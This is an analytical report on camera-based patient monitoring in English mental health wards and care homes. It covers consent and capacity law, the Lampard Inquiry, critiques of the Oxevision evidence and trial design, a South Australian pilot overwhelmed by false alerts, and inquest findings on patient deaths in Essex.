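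Oxford Health has had an opt-in rule from the start, and the trust says feedback from staff and patients has been generally positive. But it is unclear how well anyone could have informed those patients in the early days. After a pilot that began in six rooms in 2017, the trust's own report recorded a need for "greater transparency and openness from the supplier". At one point the trust suspended the system until the company gave assurances about governance and security. Nurses will struggle to explain such a system to a patient on her first night if their hospital has trouble getting clear answers from the supplier.

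The fact that 25 wards have cameras also does not show how many patients agreed to them. The refusal rate would be more informative. If a third of patients refuse and keep their cameras off, patients probably have a real choice. If almost nobody refuses on any ward, either the cameras are very popular or patients do not feel able to refuse. The inquiry's summary gives no refusal rates.

East London is the most candid of the four. Evah Marufu, its director of nursing, told the inquiry that the trust does not always seek consent, because people in seclusion are often acutely unwell and too distressed for a meaningful discussion. The trust says that asking in every case could delay monitoring and make the distress worse. This argument is persuasive for the first hours of seclusion but less so on the second day, when the patient may have calmed down enough for staff to ask her.

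Oxford's rules for seclusion are narrower. Staff may use the camera without consent if the patient lacks capacity, the patient is either refusing physical checks or posing a significant risk to others, and the whole clinical team agrees. The inquiry's summary joins these conditions with "and", which suggests that a secluded patient who has capacity can still refuse the camera.

Across the four trusts, patients have the most say over monitoring in ordinary bedrooms and the least in seclusion, where they are most confined. Campaigners can fairly object that patients lose the protection of consent when they have no other protection. The trusts can fairly reply that a heavily sedated patient behind a locked door has the greatest need for monitoring, and that he should not go without it because he cannot discuss it. Together, these points suggest that custodians should stop describing seclusion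 cameras in terms of consent. Staff impose the cameras on patients and should have to justify them like any other restriction, with a reason, a time limit and a review.

### Deciding for people who lack capacity

Consent cannot settle the matter for someone who is unable to give it, such as many people with advanced dementia. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs these decisions. An adult lacks capacity for a particular decision if a problem with her mind or brain prevents her from doing at least one of the following: understanding the relevant information, remembering it for long enough, weighing it, or communicating a choice. The test applies to one decision at one time, so a woman may be able to choose her lunch but not to decide about a camera, and she may be able to make a decision in the morning that she cannot make at night.

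If the patient lacks capacity, someone else must decide in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values, consult the people who care about her where practicable, and ask whether something less restrictive would do. NHS England told Woodward that trusts should use vision-based monitoring only with "patient and family consent in place". This is a little misleading for adults. Staff must listen to a patient's daughter, but she cannot consent on her mother's behalf unless she holds a power of attorney for such decisions or a court has appointed her.

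Suppose a woman with dementia has fallen twice at night on her way to the bathroom. She says she does not want a camera, but she cannot remember either fall and so cannot weigh the risk, and staff conclude that she lacks capacity for this decision. Her son tells them she has always been very private and used to draw the curtains before dark. A pressure mat beside the bed would alert the night staff when she got up, without filming her. If the mat works nearly as well as a camera, the staff should choose it. If she steps over it every night, the case for the camera becomes stronger, though her dislike of it still counts.

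The supplier makes strong claims for the technology's use with dementia patients. Cozens told the inquiry that it had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward. These patients' objections are also the easiest to miss, since a patient who forgets about the camera will not complain.

Substitute decisions have two weaknesses that the law does not fully fix. First, the staff who judge the patient's best interests are often the people whose work the camera makes easier. Even sincere staff may find it hard to separate her interests from their own, so an independent advocate should take part. Second, such decisions can stay in force for a long time. South London's trust relied on the best-interests process for the woman it cared for in isolation, and had a system in each area of her ward for about three years. A patient's condition can change a great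 deal in that time, so a decision that was right at first may become wrong.

### Decisions about liberty and force

Objections to cameras do not apply to a program that scores files. The argument against letting such a program decide is that some decisions are so serious that a person must make them and answer for them. Pope Leo XIV made this argument in an address to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. According to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026), he said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

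The argument does not depend on his religious authority. Suppose a program rates a man in immigration detention as likely to abscond, partly because he has had five addresses in two years, and he stays locked up. He moved often because he was working on building sites. The program may be able to list the factors behind his score, but he needs somebody who can listen to his explanation, recognise that it weakens the case for detaining him, and release him. If he stays in detention and the decision proves indefensible, he also needs somebody who has to explain it to a court and can lose their job over it. Software cannot take on that responsibility, and a supplier several contracts removed from the decision usually will not.

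The main objection to this view is that a program may make fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose officials wrongly detain ten people in every hundred, and a program would wrongly detain five. Insisting on officials then means wrongly detaining five more people in every hundred so that there is someone to blame. Defenders of human decisions can reply that officials who must give reasons will learn from their mistakes, but they may not. A better reply is that there is usually another option. The program could check the officials' decisions and send the cases where its result differs to a second official, which would catch some of the errors while people still made every decision.

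"Human oversight" is also too vague a phrase to support the argument. An officer who confirms forty of a program's recommendations in a morning is overseeing it in some sense. A stricter test would treat the decision as the program's, with the officer only signing it, unless he could explain it to the detainee without mentioning the score.

Louisiana's parole rule does not meet even the loose version of this view. Legislators answer for the rule, but only to voters. The man in the wheelchair who lost his eligibility for parole has no one he can tell that the rating is absurd in his case.

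A software alert could lead officers to use force when none is needed. Software designed to detect fights might flag two cellmates who are wrestling for fun, and officers who arrive convinced that there is a fight may use force on them. Software can reasonably send officers to the cell, but they should look through the door and judge for themselves whether there is a fight before they use force.

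Campaigners and regulators hold similar views on decisions about liberty and force. The Council of Europe also wants designated professionals to take the decisions that follow from a risk assessment. The remaining dispute is whether a person who sees the program's answer first can still decide independently. If officers nearly always follow that answer, requiring a person to decide changes very little, and supporters of the requirement would have to oppose showing officers the score to be consistent. The pope also said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the world needs institutions to put them into practice. NSUN similarly complains that NHS England's guidance is not enforced.

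### The Lampard Inquiry and the demand for a halt

The dispute over ward cameras has reached the Lampard Inquiry, which could change national practice. The inquiry is examining more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. As a statutory inquiry, it can compel witnesses to give evidence but cannot rule that anyone is legally liable. The BBC's *Outcome of Lampard Inquiry delayed by six months* describes it as the first public inquiry specifically into mental health deaths. It focuses on the Essex trust, the North East London trust and their predecessors.

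In December 2025 Brenda Campbell, a barrister for Stop Oxevision and others, asked Baroness Lampard to make an interim recommendation that the Essex trust "safely halt the use of Oxevision in inpatient bedrooms" within three months. The request covered the cameras on wards for adults, older adults and children.

This demand is narrower than some of the campaign's language. It concerns one trust and does not expressly mention seclusion rooms, where the trusts' case for monitoring is strongest. It also allows three months, which partly addresses Devanney's warning that a sudden withdrawal could create risks. NSUN goes further and wants an immediate end to Oxevision in every NHS setting.

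The campaigners want an interim recommendation because the final one is so far off. The BBC reports that the inquiry will hold two more hearings in early 2027, hear closing statements that summer and publish its final report in mid-2028. In the BBC's *Mental health inquiry evidence prompts 'refocus'*, Baroness Lampard says she would "not hesitate" to make interim recommendations, subject to the evidence she heard in the summer of 2026.

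The Lampard Inquiry (2026) heard three weeks of evidence on technology and resuscitation in July 2026. Its chair added resuscitation because families' accounts had made her concerned about continuing risks to patients. Witnesses on Oxevision included Essex staff, other trusts, bereaved families, a consultant mental health nurse and two biostatisticians.

A further hearing, on possible interim recommendations, opened in Chelmsford on 5 October. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026), it would take evidence about the whole country where appropriate. Baroness Lampard also let the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England consult each other beforehand about recommendations that might follow, so the government was at least preparing for some.

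On the day the hearing opened, Patient Safety Learning reported that Baroness Lampard would act before her final report if the evidence revealed a problem that could put patients in urgent danger. Some of the campaigners' arguments meet this test better than others. If staff rely on cameras and stop checking patients, that is plainly a safety risk. Invasion of privacy and doubtful consent are not obviously safety risks, unless the distress they cause makes patients more ill, as Miss B says it did. Baroness Lampard could therefore accept that round-the-clock filming wrongs patients and still leave the matter until 2028.

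Campaigners and trusts also disagree about who has to prove what. Campaigners treat the camera like a drug, which must be shown to work before patients are given it. Trusts that already have the cameras tend to ask for proof that removing them would be safe. The campaigners' approach is fairer to a patient who did not want the camera, since filming intrudes on her whether or not it helps her. The trusts' caution is reasonable for patients who want their cameras to stay on, or who would be in danger if staff suddenly stopped receiving bed alerts.

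Baroness Lampard does not appear to have issued any interim recommendations. The latest item on the Lampard Inquiry's *Updates* page announces the hearings planned for 2027. Ireton notes in a briefing written for the inquiry that if she issues interim recommendations, the bodies concerned do not have to respond formally.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could go further, because it can issue binding orders and fines. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision asked it to examine whether the system collects, processes and keeps patients' data lawfully. Williamson reported in June 2026 that the ICO had opened an investigation into the supplier, but gave no findings. The ICO has published little on the subject. Its *IC-364054-M6F0* (2025), a website entry from March, shows that it refused to disclose how many complaints about Oxevision it had received, or how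 many of the privacy assessments that organisations write before using such a system.

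## Does monitoring reduce deaths and injuries?

Nobody has yet shown that vision-based monitoring reduces deaths. The studies that come closest counted self-harm, falls and assaults on English mental health wards, and mostly reported fewer of these after a hospital installed cameras. Two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, read 45 papers on the technology for the Lampard Inquiry (2026), the public inquiry into deaths in Essex. They told the inquiry on 23 July that they knew of no randomised trial of Oxevision in mental health wards.

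In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the device. Without randomisation, they can mistake the effect of some other change for the device's effect. If a ward installs cameras in March and gets a better manager in April, researchers who compare the year before with the year after will attribute any improvement the manager made to the cameras. This problem, called confounding, affects every study of ward cameras so far.

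### What three reviews concluded

Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024) conducted the broadest review, *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*. They searched for research on any kind of surveillance technology in psychiatric wards and found 32 studies, nine of them on vision-based monitoring. The rest covered CCTV, body-worn cameras, GPS trackers and wearable sensors. They rated half of the 32 studies as low quality. Nine papers declared a conflict of interest, such as funding from a company that makes the technology or authors who worked for one.

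The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine their results into one estimate. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that these technologies make wards safer or cheaper. The cameras may still work, since a device that saved one life in every hundred wards each year could easily have gone unnoticed in studies of this size. The review also excluded care homes and wards solely for dementia, and only two of its studies were reported to include patients under 18.

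The consultancy SQW carried out a faster review for the CQC, based on 68 documents and 11 interviews. SQW reported in March 2024, and the CQC published the findings 17 months later. Most of the evidence on self-harm came from a single study. People with experience of the technology also gave SQW accounts suggesting that it could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it takes. According to Christodoulou, SQW found that much of the evidence came from organisations with an interest in the technology or from campaigners against it.

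Donnelly and Christodoulou had more recent papers to review and reached a similar view, finding "only limited and cautious support" for using Oxevision in mental health wards. The three reviews drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement shows that different experts judged those studies to be weak, but it adds no new evidence about the cameras.

The statisticians estimated that about a third of the papers they read involved a conflict of interest at the time of the work. Donnelly did not think this made a study worthless, since companies often take part in good medical research. But good trials usually have safeguards, such as publishing the plan of analysis before seeing the data, or giving the data to an analyst who doesn't know which group had the device.

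Hospitals have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Leicestershire's trust piloted Oxevision and decided not to adopt it, partly because it thought the evidence was lacking and partly because it already had technology with some of the same functions.

### The controlled pilot

Most claims about self-harm come from a single study, a pilot by Ndebele and colleagues at the Coventry and Warwickshire trust. They compared two wards that had Oxevision, one for men and one for women, with two that did not. They counted self-harm in bedrooms before and after installation, using the trust's routine incident reports. Employees of the supplier took part in the study.

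Ndebele and colleagues reported a 44% relative reduction in bedroom self-harm, which was statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). But on the monitored wards themselves, self-harm fell by only 22%. That fall was not significant, and the range of plausible results included an increase.

Both percentages come from the same data. They differ because self-harm rose on the control wards, and the two published figures imply a rise of about 39%. The table sets self-harm on each pair of wards at 100 before the installation.

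| Wards | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Oxevision | 100 | 78 | 22% fall |
| Without Oxevision | 100 | 139 | 39% rise |

If the monitored wards had followed the same path as the control wards, they would have ended at 139. They ended at 78, which is 44% lower. The relative result could be significant even though the simple fall was not, because 78 is much further from 139 than from 100.

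The 44% figure is therefore right only if self-harm would also have risen by 39% on the monitored wards if they had not had cameras, and nobody knows whether it would have. Ndebele and colleagues chose control wards with similar patients, size and ways of working, but they did not assign the cameras at random. With two wards in each group, one or two very unwell patients could account for much of the rise. Donnelly said she would want to know why self-harm had increased on the control wards before relying on the comparison.

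In an editorial criticising the study, Chua argued that comparing a fall on one ward with a rise on another exaggerates the benefit. Christodoulou thought this was fair. But the 22% fall is not the true effect either. A control group is meant to show what would have happened anyway, and a researcher who ignores it because its result is inconvenient is only comparing before with after. Donnelly pointed out that a 22% fall on the monitored wards would be much more impressive if self-harm had risen across many control wards. The pilot was too small to show whether the 22% fall or the larger difference between the wards is closer to the true effect.

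The CQC's summary of SQW's review gives the 44% figure but omits the less favourable 22% and the rise on the control wards. Griffiths and colleagues gave both percentages in 2024, when they warned that forecasts of savings from the cameras might be too high. *Correction* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) credits this argument to the Stop Oxevision campaign and does not change any of the numbers.

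The pilot's headline result also covers only bedrooms, where the cameras are. A patient who knows her bedroom has a camera may harm herself elsewhere, and the bedroom count would then fall even though she was no safer. A better study would count every injury on the ward.

### Studies without a control group

In an earlier study, Ndebele and a different team followed 31 patients on a 12-bedroom psychiatric intensive care ward for men. They compared the year before installation with the year after and reported fewer assaults and fewer injections of fast-acting sedatives following assaults. Two of the authors worked for the supplier, and another of its employees helped compile and analyse the data.

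Assaults in bedrooms also fell, but not significantly. The cameras were only in the bedrooms, so if they had caused the overall fall, the clearest improvement should have been there. The number of bedroom assaults may have been too small to show an effect, but something else could equally have calmed the ward that year. The authors acknowledged that their sample was small and that they had no control group.

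Kekic and colleagues combined incident data from six NHS trusts to get a larger sample. They examined self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and forced sedation, and described a "promising association" between the cameras and fewer incidents. They called for studies with stronger controls.

Combining small studies reduces random error, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, but it does not remove a bias that the studies share. Hospitals often buy safety equipment after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. If six trusts all did this, combining their results would make a biased estimate look more precise. Christodoulou also noted that Kekic and colleagues used a method that assumes the cameras have the same true effect everywhere, but did not formally test this assumption.

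A journal retracted the first version of their paper, from 2023, because some of the authors worked for the supplier and had not declared this in the conflict-of-interest section. They had named their employer elsewhere in the paper, but the journal hides authors' names and affiliations from its reviewers, so the reviewers could not have known. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors, and an extended version came out in 2026. The retraction concerned disclosure and does not show that the data were wrong.

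All of these studies took place on mental health wards in England. A county jail that wants cameras to detect medical emergencies would have to assume that they work as well in a crowded cell, with officers answering the alerts instead of nurses.

### What accuracy and cost studies add

Some of the research supports the narrower claim that Oxevision can measure pulse and breathing. Christodoulou said that its readings were comparable to those taken by ward staff under the right conditions. The patient had to keep still, for example, and the researchers had tested only a certain range of skin tones. Tattoos can also interfere with the readings. The studies on mental health wards did not report patients' skin colour, so a hospital cannot tell from them whether the system works equally well for all its patients.

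An accurate reading protects a patient only if somebody takes it at the right moment and acts on it. In the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* (2025), the supplier's witness, Laura Cozens, names two parts of the platform that are regulated medical devices, the vital signs function and a sleep module. She does not list the alerts that are supposed to bring staff to a patient in danger, so a hospital manager can't take the words "medical device" as proof that the alerts prevent injuries.

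Four economic studies, all with declared conflicts of interest, used estimates from other research to calculate what a hospital would save with the cameras if those estimates were right. They did not test whether patients were safer. In Malcolm and colleagues' model, the savings on acute wards came mainly from a 20% cut in the hours that staff spend watching patients one to one. The plausible range for that figure ran from a 36% cut to a 13% increase.

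A second model by Malcolm and colleagues, for intensive care wards, forecast savings of about £72,000 a year for an average ward. When they left out the uncertain change in one-to-one hours, the forecast fell to £1,140. A journal retracted another of the four papers, by Buckley and colleagues, on 15 July 2026. Among other problems, the authors did not have access to the clinical data from all the studies behind their model.

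A manager who budgets for £72,000 of savings will have to make most of them by scheduling fewer hours of observation, whether or not the cameras have made those hours unnecessary.

### Falls among older people

Falls are a better test of monitoring than deaths, because they are common and staff can sometimes prevent them. Wright and Singh studied Oxevision on two dementia wards at a hospital in the Coventry and Warwickshire trust. They compared the 12 months before installation with the 22 months after, and reported fewer falls in bedrooms at night, fewer moderate falls and fewer visits to accident and emergency.

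They also found that hours of close observation had dropped by 71%, but they did not draw conclusions from this because the trust had changed its policy during the study. The same caution should apply to the falls, since a policy that changes how closely nurses watch patients could also change how often they fall. Christodoulou described the study as a starting point whose results would be hard to apply elsewhere.

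Two larger trials of simpler alarms found no significant reduction in falls. In *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls in Hospitalized Patients*, Shorr, Chandler and colleagues (2012) randomised 16 units of an American hospital, which treated more than 27,000 patients during the trial. Nurses on half of the units received training and support to use bed alarms, and they used far more of them. In *REFINE*, Sahota, Drummond and colleagues (2014) randomised 1,839 older hospital patients in England and gave one group pressure sensors on their beds and chairs, linked to nurses' pagers.

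These trials are more than a decade old, and neither involved cameras or took place in a care home, but their results are a good reason not to assume that a newer sensor will do better. A nurse learns much the same thing from Oxevision's bed alert as from a pressure sensor, that someone is getting up. If she is at the other end of the corridor, the patient may fall before she arrives.

A device that detects falls after they happen can shorten the time a resident spends on the floor, but it cannot reduce the number of falls. The shorter wait matters a great deal to someone who would otherwise lie there until morning. Researchers should therefore measure how long residents wait for help and how many become seriously ill as a result. A South Australian pilot of AI cameras in care homes provides more information about how staff responded to alerts than about injuries.

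### The dispute over the high-secure hospital study

The Broadmoor study by Dewa and colleagues has become part of this argument, but it consisted of interviews and did not measure safety outcomes. Porter and Edwards criticised it in a comment titled "Surveillance is not safety", and the researchers replied in May 2026.

In *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) denied recommending a trial in which Oxevision replaced in-person checks. They said they had suggested a pilot comparing the system with and without such checks. The difference seems small, since patients in the group without checks would have only the cameras. Testing this might be reasonable one day, but not before someone has shown that the cameras bring help in time.

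Porter and Edwards also objected that the paper misrepresented how Oxevision works. Staff told the researchers they reassured patients that the camera was not recording all the time, but it records continuously while it is on. Dewa and colleagues replied that they had to report what people told them, and that they had called for better education about the camera. This is a fair defence of quoting the staff, but readers needed to know that the reassurance was wrong, especially as the paper found that acceptance was lower where people understood the system less.

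The critics had also written that the researchers did not seek ethical approval. The researchers replied that they had, and that a tool from the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, classed the work as a service evaluation, not research. The hospital already had the cameras, so the study did not expose any patient to a new device.

Several participants remembered a man's death, which is the most important point for safety. Some patients said the system had neither detected his decline nor prevented his death, and one thought he had been in a blind spot. A staff member said the recordings had helped establish when he died. Both accounts may be true, because a camera can help investigators even if it did not help the patient. In their reply, Dewa and colleagues took the death as a sign that the system needs to detect deterioration better. That is sensible, but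 one death cannot show how often the system succeeds or fails.

### What the supplier's counts measure

The company supports its case with counts of incidents. BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* reports that Cozens told the inquiry of 1,774 incidents in which the system had helped staff respond when patients might otherwise have come to serious harm. The company has also said that its system flagged hundreds of self-harm incidents on Essex wards.

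These numbers do suggest that some alerts coincide with real emergencies, and the alerts may well have saved some patients. But they do not show how many. To work that out, someone would have to estimate what would have happened without the alert:

injuries prevented = dangerous incidents flagged × (chance of timely help with the alert − chance of timely help without it)

Suppose a company's monitoring system flags 1,000 incidents, 300 of which would have caused serious injury if nobody had come. If staff arrive in time in 70% of those 300 cases with the alert, and would have done so in 40% without it, the system has prevented 90 injuries. If a nurse was usually nearby and would have arrived in time in 65% of the 300 cases anyway, the system has prevented 15. The company could truthfully report 1,000 flagged incidents in either case.

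A count like this also leaves out the incidents the system missed. A system that flagged 400 incidents of self-harm would have caught nearly all of them if the total was 420, but only a fifth if it was 2,000. The total would have to come from hospital records, which may be incomplete. In July 2026 staff witnesses acknowledged to the Lampard Inquiry that record-keeping at the Essex trust had been deficient. One of them, Brian O'Donnell, raised concerns about how the trust handled incident reports and mentioned 4,000 that it had asked him to deal with.

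A high number of flagged incidents is not clearly a good sign, because the number will rise if more patients on a ward start to harm themselves and would fall if the cameras discouraged self-harm, as the supplier's supporters hope. The count also cannot include a patient who came to harm because staff trusted the camera and skipped a check.

The company could make its figures much more useful without a trial. Independent clinicians could use the system's alert logs and stored video to review a random sample of 200 flagged incidents, judging how dangerous each one was and when the next check was due. They should also review a sample of serious injuries that the system did not flag. Their judgements would be imperfect but would provide a rough estimate of the benefit.

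### A trial that could settle the question

The ward is the natural unit to randomise in a trial of cameras. Donnelly said that researchers could instead randomise patients or rooms, but the same nurses would then look after people with and without cameras. If alerts from monitored rooms kept the nurses busy, they might neglect people without cameras, and the trial would overstate the cameras' benefit. Buckley and colleagues, whose paper the journal later retracted, also recommended a trial that randomised groups such as wards.

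Researchers could randomly choose wards where staff offer the camera, and let each patient refuse it. They would then compare all the patients on those wards, including those who refused, with all the patients on the other wards. If they included only the patients who accepted, they might measure the difference between trusting and frightened patients instead of the camera's effect.

The main outcome should be deaths and serious injuries anywhere on the ward. Alerts are unsuitable because only the monitored wards have them. Minor incidents are not much better, because cameras reveal some that staff would not otherwise record, whereas injuries that need hospital treatment are harder to overlook. Clinicians who do not know which wards have cameras should judge the cases. The researchers should also record how often staff check patients in person, how long they spend talking to them, and whether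 the cameras cause distress.

Deaths are what matter most, but they are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of wards to detect a difference. A standard formula gives the minimum number of ward-years in each group, where one ward-year means one ward followed for one year:

ward-years = 7.84 × (rate without cameras + rate with cameras) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

Suppose a 20-bed ward has one death every ten years of a kind that monitoring might prevent, and that cameras cut such deaths by a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.075 a year. A trial comparing wards with and without cameras would need about 2,200 ward-years in each group, or 440 wards for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, with a 5% risk of a false positive if cameras had no effect.

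Some wards are also more dangerous than others, which makes a real effect harder to detect. To account for this, the table uses a standard deviation for wards' underlying rates of half the average. The rates are assumed for illustration.

| Outcome | Assumed rate per ward without cameras | Reduction to detect | Length of trial | Wards in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | One every ten years | 25% | Five years | About 490 |
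| Deaths | One every ten years | 50% | Five years | About 105 |
| Serious injuries | Six a year | 25% | One year | About 90 |

A trial would need 980 wards to detect a 25% reduction in deaths, as many wards as 38 trusts the size of Oxford Health would have. The pilot at Coventry and Warwickshire had four wards. A trial of serious injuries would need about 180, which several large trusts could provide together. It could leave some doubt about deaths, since cameras might prevent falls without helping a patient who quietly stops breathing. But if the cameras did not reduce serious injuries at all, it would be much harder to believe that they saved many lives.

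Fiona Scolding, the supplier's barrister, put to the statisticians the ethical objection that doctors who already know a treatment works should not withhold it from half of their patients for the sake of research. Donnelly agreed that compelling evidence of a benefit would raise this problem, but said the situation is different when nobody is yet certain of the benefit. Campaigners could object instead that it is wrong to film more patients to find out whether monitoring helps.

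A trial that staggers the removal of cameras could meet part of both objections. Some trusts are already removing their cameras or considering it, and they cannot safely do so everywhere on the same day. They could draw lots to decide which wards switch them off first, restore any checks that the cameras had replaced, and compare injuries on those wards with injuries on the wards still waiting. The trial would not require any new patient to accept a camera or any ward to lose one that the trust had meant to keep.

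## Do staff answer the alarms, or rely on them in place of care?

A monitor that detects an emergency helps a patient only if somebody goes to her. Counts of falls and injuries do not show whether anybody did, but there is better evidence from a failed pilot in two Australian care homes and from inquests into deaths on psychiatric wards in Essex. In the Australian homes, staff received so many false alerts that they could no longer answer them all. On the Essex wards, staff reset an alert without checking the patient, and some used cameras instead of going to see patients.

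### The South Australian pilot

In March 2021 South Australia's health department put cameras and microphones in the bedrooms and common areas of two homes it ran. One was Northgate House, which SA Health describes as a specialist residential mental health service, and the other belonged to Mount Pleasant District Hospital. The minister told the Parliament of South Australia (2021) that, as far as he knew, no other Australian government had tried this.

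The pilot was smaller and more expensive than planned. A member of the Parliament of South Australia (2022) said that it was originally meant to cover at least five homes for A$500,000, and that one company had withdrawn because it was worried about its intellectual property. The government's reply, in the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, gave the final cost as A$839,564, or about A$14,700 for each of the 57 residents.

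Residents or their guardians could refuse to have the bedroom devices switched on. According to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, 41 of the 57 agreed. More than a quarter did not, which suggests that families had a real choice.

The software monitored video and audio for falls, calls for help, screams and people needing assistance. When it detected one, it sent a text message to a monitoring centre, which passed the message on to staff in the home. Engineers spent four months calibrating the system, which shortened the active trial.

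SA Health hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate the pilot. PwC found that the department and the homes had expected up to 10 false alerts a day. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports that they got about three times as many, or more than 12,000 over the year. The system was too sensitive to noise, and it could not tell people from objects until the supplier patched it.

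Carers kneeling to help residents set off many of the false alerts. In October 2021 the project added an alert for "sit-falls", meant to deal with crouching movements. But carers often drop to one knee to help someone in a chair, and the software also classed this as a fall, so false alerts rose sharply.

In the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least once they did not respond when a resident had actually fallen. PwC's published findings do not include how long the resident waited or how badly they were hurt.

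Residents mostly did not mind the false alerts, and some found the extra attention comforting. PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse, but Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia* (2022) said the trial suggested that video surveillance may disrupt care. That seems likely, since a carer who is answering a false alert is not helping anyone else, but the pilot did not measure what care residents missed.

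The pilot is good evidence of how staff behave when a system gives them far more alerts than they can handle, but its 2021 software is a poor guide to what a supplier could sell today. PwC did not assess the technology's capabilities, and it thought more testing before the launch might have helped. The government left the cameras installed but switched off.

### How many alerts staff can answer

Over a year, 12,000 false alerts come to about 33 a day. If each takes five minutes to check, staff spend two hours and 45 minutes a day on them, although one aim of the pilot was to make their work easier.

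How much attention an alert deserves depends on how often alerts are real:

share of alerts that are real = real events detected ÷ (real events detected + false alerts)

If the two homes together had one real event a day and the software detected every one, one alert in 34, or about 3%, would be real. With the 10 false alerts a day that the homes had expected, 9% would be real.

The share of alerts that were real may have been much lower, because the software also missed events. InnovationAus reports that the software detected 2% of actual events at the start and 22% by the final months. If 22% is the share of real events it caught, it was still missing nearly four out of five, and at 33 false alerts a day, only about one alert in 150 would have been real.

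The figure could instead mean that 22 of every 100 alerts were real. In that case, the software had become much more reliable by the time staff stopped answering every alert. That would raise a different worry, that poor early performance can lead staff to ignore a system even after it has improved.

The obvious remedy is to make the software less sensitive. The table shows what this might do in a home with one real emergency a day. The first two false-alert rates come from the pilot, and everything else, including how often staff answer, is invented for illustration.

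| Sensitivity | False alerts a day | Emergencies detected, out of 100 | Share of alerts staff answer | Emergencies answered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33 | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| Medium | 10 | 75 | 80% | 60 |
| Low | 2 | 45 | 95% | 43 |

The medium setting misses 15 more emergencies than the high one, but residents get help more often because staff answer more of the alerts. Switching from high to medium is worthwhile if it makes staff at least a fifth more likely to respond. The low setting is too low because the software misses more than half of the emergencies, even though staff answer nearly every alert it sends.

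A manager who relied on complaints would probably choose the low setting anyway, because staff notice every false alert but nobody notices a missed fall until someone finds the resident. To choose well, the home would have to test the software on falls it knows about from other records and measure how often staff respond at each setting.

Better software could reduce false alerts without missing more emergencies, for example by distinguishing a kneeling carer from a fallen resident. A cruder fix, suppressing alerts whenever a carer is in the room, would have stopped many of the pilot's false alerts. But it would also have hidden any abuse by a carer, which the project was partly meant to detect.

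### What inquests found about three deaths in Essex

Sonia Hayes, the area coroner for Essex, has reported to the Essex trust on the deaths of two young patients on wards with Oxevision. English coroners send such reports when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths. An inquest jury decides how someone died, but not who is legally liable.

#### Elise Sebastian

Elise Sebastian was 16 when staff found her unresponsive in her room at the St Aubyn Centre in Colchester on 17 April 2021. She died two days later. *Elise Sebastian* (Hayes, 2026) records the jury's unanimous view that she might have survived, or at least lived longer, if her care had not failed in several ways. The jury also found that neglect had contributed to her death.

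Staff were supposed to keep Elise in constant sight whenever she was in her bedroom. Images from Oxevision showed her going in alone at about 6.10 pm, and staff did not find her until about 6.29 pm. Her observation record listed her in a communal area at 6.10 pm and 6.20 pm, and the trust accepts that staff falsified it.

The evidence about the alert is less clear. BBC News' *Neglect at unit led to teenager's death* reports that the inquest heard the bathroom alert was on mute and Elise had been alone for 28 minutes. But Hayes records a dispute over whether anyone could turn down or mute the office terminal. The inquest established only that a doctor had turned the volume down on an unrelated occasion. The jury's conclusion does not mention the alert, so solicitor Nina Ali's statement that staff muted it remains an allegation supported by some evidence.

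The alert might not have reached anyone even at full volume. Poor wi-fi had stopped the ward's tablets from working. The managers overseeing the pilot had told the ward to have someone watch the fixed monitor in the office until the wi-fi was repaired, but the ward did not. Its clinical lead, Brian O'Donnell, told the inquest that he did not think watching the monitor would be a good use of anyone's time.

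The workload helps explain his reasoning. The person assigned to observations had to make about 66 an hour, which allows less than 55 seconds for each, including walking between patients and recording what they saw. Hayes called this "not logistically possible" and found that managers knew. O'Donnell said he had constantly raised concerns about staffing.

The managers also missed a warning sign in the lack of incident reports about the wi-fi. They knew about the trouble and had asked the ward to file a report whenever it occurred, but when none came, they did not ask why. When no reports arrive about a known fault, people have most likely stopped reporting it.

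Many staff came quickly once someone found Elise, but they were slow to use the equipment. An expert witness said they took seven minutes to use the defibrillator, when the recommended maximum is three. Hayes did not think the delays in the response directly caused Elise's death, but they show that a fast alert would not have guaranteed fast treatment.

#### Morgan-Rose Hart

The clearest findings about an ignored alert concern Morgan-Rose Hart, who was 18 and detained on a ward in Harlow. On 6 July 2022 Oxevision raised a red alert because she had been in her bathroom too long. Staff had to check in person on anyone who spent more than three minutes there. Instead, somebody reset the alert at 3.31 pm, and nobody went to her until 4.20 pm. She died six days later.

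In *Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023), the jury found that staff had muted or reset alerts without following the correct procedure, and that this contributed to Hart being left alone for about 50 minutes. The jury concluded that she died by misadventure, meaning she did not intend to die, and that neglect contributed to her death.

Staff tried several times to take her pulse and breathing rate from the screen, but the system could not measure them because it showed her in the bathroom. Each failed attempt was a reason to check on her in person. Staff last physically checked on her at 2.06 pm, although she was supposed to have a check every hour and her records contained later entries.

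The system recorded when someone reset the alert, but neither Hayes nor the trust could establish who, because the trust had no accurate record of who held which security pass and staff borrowed one another's.

#### Sophie Alderman

Sophie Alderman, 27, died in her bedroom at Rochford Hospital on 19 August 2022. Her mother, Tammy Smith, told Hits Radio that the alert function "failed to protect her when it mattered most" and that nobody had answered an alert.

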